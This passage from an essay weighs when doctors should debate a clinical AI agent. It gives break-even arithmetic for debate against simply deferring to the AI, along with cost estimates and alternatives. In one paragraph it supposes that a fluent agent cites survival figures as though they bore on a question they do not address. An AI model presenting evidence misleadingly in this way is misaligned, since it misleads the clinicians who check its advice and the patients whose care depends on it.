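|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| Only the doctor right | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Only the agent right | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Doctor right alone | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| Right after debate | 88 | 86.5 | 89.5 |

A doctor who imitates the agent picks up 12 of its right answers and 6 of its wrong ones. The doctor then does better alone, but the pair does worse, because debate can't correct mistakes that both sides make. A doctor who learns from outcomes picks up fewer of the agent's right answers but none of its mistakes, so the pair improves. The requirements to learn and to have different reasons therefore conflict mainly when one side treats the other's opinion as the correct answer.

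Using the same AI can also make doctors' judgments more alike. The radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start agreed with one another more than those who answered first (0.55 against 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). This happened within one experiment, so it wasn't learning, and some of the extra agreement was on correct answers. But de Jong suggests that persuasion by AI could in time shape a whole profession's norms. A colleague's second opinion would then be less independent too.

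A hospital can preserve some of the difference between the two sides by having both learn from how patients fared rather than from each other's conclusions. Where no one learns the outcomes, each side can learn only from the other, and the conflict is hard to avoid.

### When the criterion turns out to be wrong

Suppose the doctor and the agent agree to judge an 84-year-old patient's options by survival at thirty days. The model predicts a 94% chance of survival with a week of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, and 92% with tablets at home. The agent recommends the hospital. While arguing for tablets, the doctor mentions that after her last hospital stay the patient could not climb her own stairs for months. When they ask her, she says she most wants to go on living in her own house, which survival at thirty days doesn't measure.

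This is a good reason to change the criterion, and it emerged from the debate. But a doctor who was losing the argument would also have a motive to change it, and people readily choose criteria that favour the option they already prefer. A hospital that never allowed a change would prevent this rationalisation, but it would treat the patient according to a goal that isn't hers.

The patient can settle most of the question. If she says she would accept a survival chance two percentage points lower to avoid another hospital stay, the new criterion comes from her, not from the side that benefits. The doctor can also consider whether the same criterion should apply to the next patient like her, even if it then favours the agent's recommendation. An agent may propose a new criterion too, but for the same reason it shouldn't approve its own proposal.

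The goal for this patient can change without changing how the hospital tests whether debates are worth holding. The doctor and the patient should use the new goal immediately. But when the hospital compares debated with undebated cases, it should still score this case on thirty-day survival, and add living at home as a measure only for later patients. Otherwise doctors could make any debate look successful by changing the measure partway through.

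A new criterion can also leave one side with little relevant evidence. The model learned to predict survival, so the doctor can't use its 94% and 92% to judge whether the patient will manage her stairs. A fluent agent might still cite those figures as if they applied. The two sides would again share a goal, but only the doctor would have relevant evidence until someone found data on how similar patients recovered.

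### When one side is far ahead

Li requires both sides to have a high level of expertise but doesn't say how high. For yes-or-no decisions, we can make this requirement precise by asking how good a debate must be to lead to better decisions than simply following the AI.

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, b the share in which both sides are right, and d the share in which they disagree. If the debate settles a share q of the disagreements correctly, the final accuracy is b + qd. This equals the AI's own accuracy when

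q = (a − b) / d.

If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the doctor is right in a share h, and their errors are independent, then the share where both are right is b = ah, and the share where exactly one is right is d = a(1 − h) + h(1 − a). If the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, b is 63% and d is 34%. The AI alone is right in 27% of all cases, so q, its share of the cases where exactly one is right, is 27/34, or 79%.

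| Doctor right | AI right | Both right | Disagree | Break-even q | Accuracy if debate settles 80% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 32% | 50% | 89.6% |
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 34% | 79% | 90.2% |
| 70% | 98% | 68.6% | 30.8% | 95% | 93.2% |

The numerator, a − b, is the share of cases in which only the AI is right. The break-even rate is therefore the AI's success rate in disagreements, and a debate has to find the right answer more often than always choosing the AI's answer would. In the last row, a debate that settles 80% of disagreements correctly would lower accuracy from 98% to 93.2%, and even a perfect debate would raise it only to 99.4%. So a doctor who is right 70% of the time may be expert enough to debate one AI but not another.

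Shared errors further raise the share of disagreements that the debate must settle correctly. In the second row, the doctor and the AI are both wrong in 3% of cases. If they were both wrong in 8%, the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in only 2%, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in 22%, and the debate would have to settle 92% of disagreements correctly.

Researchers can measure the rate that a hospital would compare with q, which is the proportion of final answers that are correct when the person and the AI initially disagreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports this rate for an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice. Readers can't work it out from overall accuracy alone, because that also includes the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

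AI already does much better than physicians in some tests of diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references.

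A diagnosis has many possible answers, so two sides can disagree and both be wrong. The calculation therefore has to count the cases in which exactly one side is right. If the errors were independent, both sides would be right in 30% of cases and exactly one in 59%. A debate would have to pick the right answer in (83 − 30)/59, or about 90%, of the cases where exactly one side was right. On a set of more typical emergency cases, where the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%, the figure would be 82%. Both figures would be higher if the AI and the physicians tended to get the same cases wrong.

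People have chosen between two answers about this well in some judged debates. Khan and others (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time, and Michael and others (2023) found 84%. Both figures are high enough for the emergency cases and a little too low for the hard ones. But those judges were answering questions about a text that the debaters could quote. Carro's judges, who had to decide about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, did much worse. It is not clear which result a hard diagnosis would resemble. Microsoft tested physicians working individually, and teams of specialists might have narrowed the gap between physicians and the system. It plans a hospital study that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations of the same patients. If the researchers report which cases each side got right, a hospital could calculate q from the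 actual overlap instead of assuming independence.

The arithmetic also leaves out diagnoses that neither side had before the discussion. If their errors were independent, both sides would be wrong in about 11% of the hard cases. If they found the right diagnosis through discussion in a quarter of those, the required share would fall from 90% to 85%.

Private information also matters. Physicians and the AI worked on simulated cases and could get the same facts by asking for them. At a bedside, the doctor may notice something the AI doesn't know to ask about, and then the AI's accuracy without that fact is the wrong baseline. But this is a stronger argument for telling the agent what the doctor noticed than for debating with it. The doctor could report that the abdomen is soft, let the agent revise its estimate, and then follow its advice.

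Accuracy doesn't determine who has the right to decide. A patient can refuse an operation even if there is a 98% chance that the AI is right that the operation would prolong her life, because she may not think the extra time is worth the pain. She needs an explanation she can question, even if her questions don't improve the AI's prediction.

### When a disagreement is worth arguing

Debates take time, so the doctor and the agent shouldn't argue about everything. Let s be the chance that a debate settles the disagreement correctly, r the chance that the hospital's usual choice would be right, V the harm that a wrong decision does, and c the cost of the debate. Arguing is worthwhile if

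(s − r) × V > c.

If the usual choice is to follow the AI, r is the break-even rate q. Suppose the doctor and AI who are right 70% and 90% of the time settle 85% of their disagreements correctly by debating. Each debate then raises the chance of a right decision by about 5.6 percentage points, so preventing one wrong decision takes about 18 debates. At four minutes each, roughly the time people took in the experiment on university applicants, those debates would take 72 minutes of the doctor's time. That would be justified for suspected appendicitis, but not for a choice between two similar painkillers. If s is below r, debating makes decisions worse, so it would do harm even if it took no time.

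Some disagreements don't affect the decision. If the hospital treats patients whose chance of infection is above 50%, a doctor who estimates 60% and an agent that estimates 85% should both recommend treatment. They can debate the 25-point difference later, when it might help with another decision, such as when to stop the antibiotic.

The doctor usually won't know s for a particular patient, but a past record and a specific objection both help to estimate it. If the doctor can name a fact that the agent lacks or has misread, such as the three flights of stairs, the chance of correcting the agent is probably well above average. A general feeling that the agent is wrong is a weaker reason to argue at length with an AI that usually wins such disagreements, though it may be a reason to look at the patient again.

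Commercial pressure could lead hospitals to use debate too little. De Jong points out that organisations often adopt AI to work faster, and that a tool that makes people stop and think competes with tools that don't. Time spent on debate immediately reduces the number of patients a doctor sees, while the mistakes it prevents may never be recorded.

When a requirement fails, the hospital has several alternatives to human-AI debate.

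| What is missing | Alternative | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor can't tell the AI's good arguments from its bad ones | Defer to the AI, after telling it what only the doctor knows | Nobody corrects the AI's remaining mistakes |
| Neither side has a fact that would decide the matter | Gather more evidence | Delay, and sometimes risk from the test |
| The two sides have different goals or can't follow each other's reasons | Ask a third party | The third party may share one side's errors |
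| The doctor can't find out what the agent left out | Use a judged debate | The doctor still has to pick the right side |

Gathering evidence is often the best of these, but an AI's answer can make people less willing to do it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. In one, participants without an AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI almost never declined. In another, AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence. The doctor should therefore decide whether there is enough evidence before looking at the agent's answer. The agent can still help to choose the next test.

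The right third party depends on the dispute. If the doctor and the agent disagree about what matters, they should ask the patient. If they disagree about the diagnosis, a specialist who has seen neither answer is better than a colleague who has read the agent's. The hospital may need a rule for when to consult a third party, because Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed with them.

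A judged debate helps most when the record is too long for the doctor to search for what the agent left out. But if the doctor would otherwise follow the AI, the same break-even rate applies to choosing between the two debaters.
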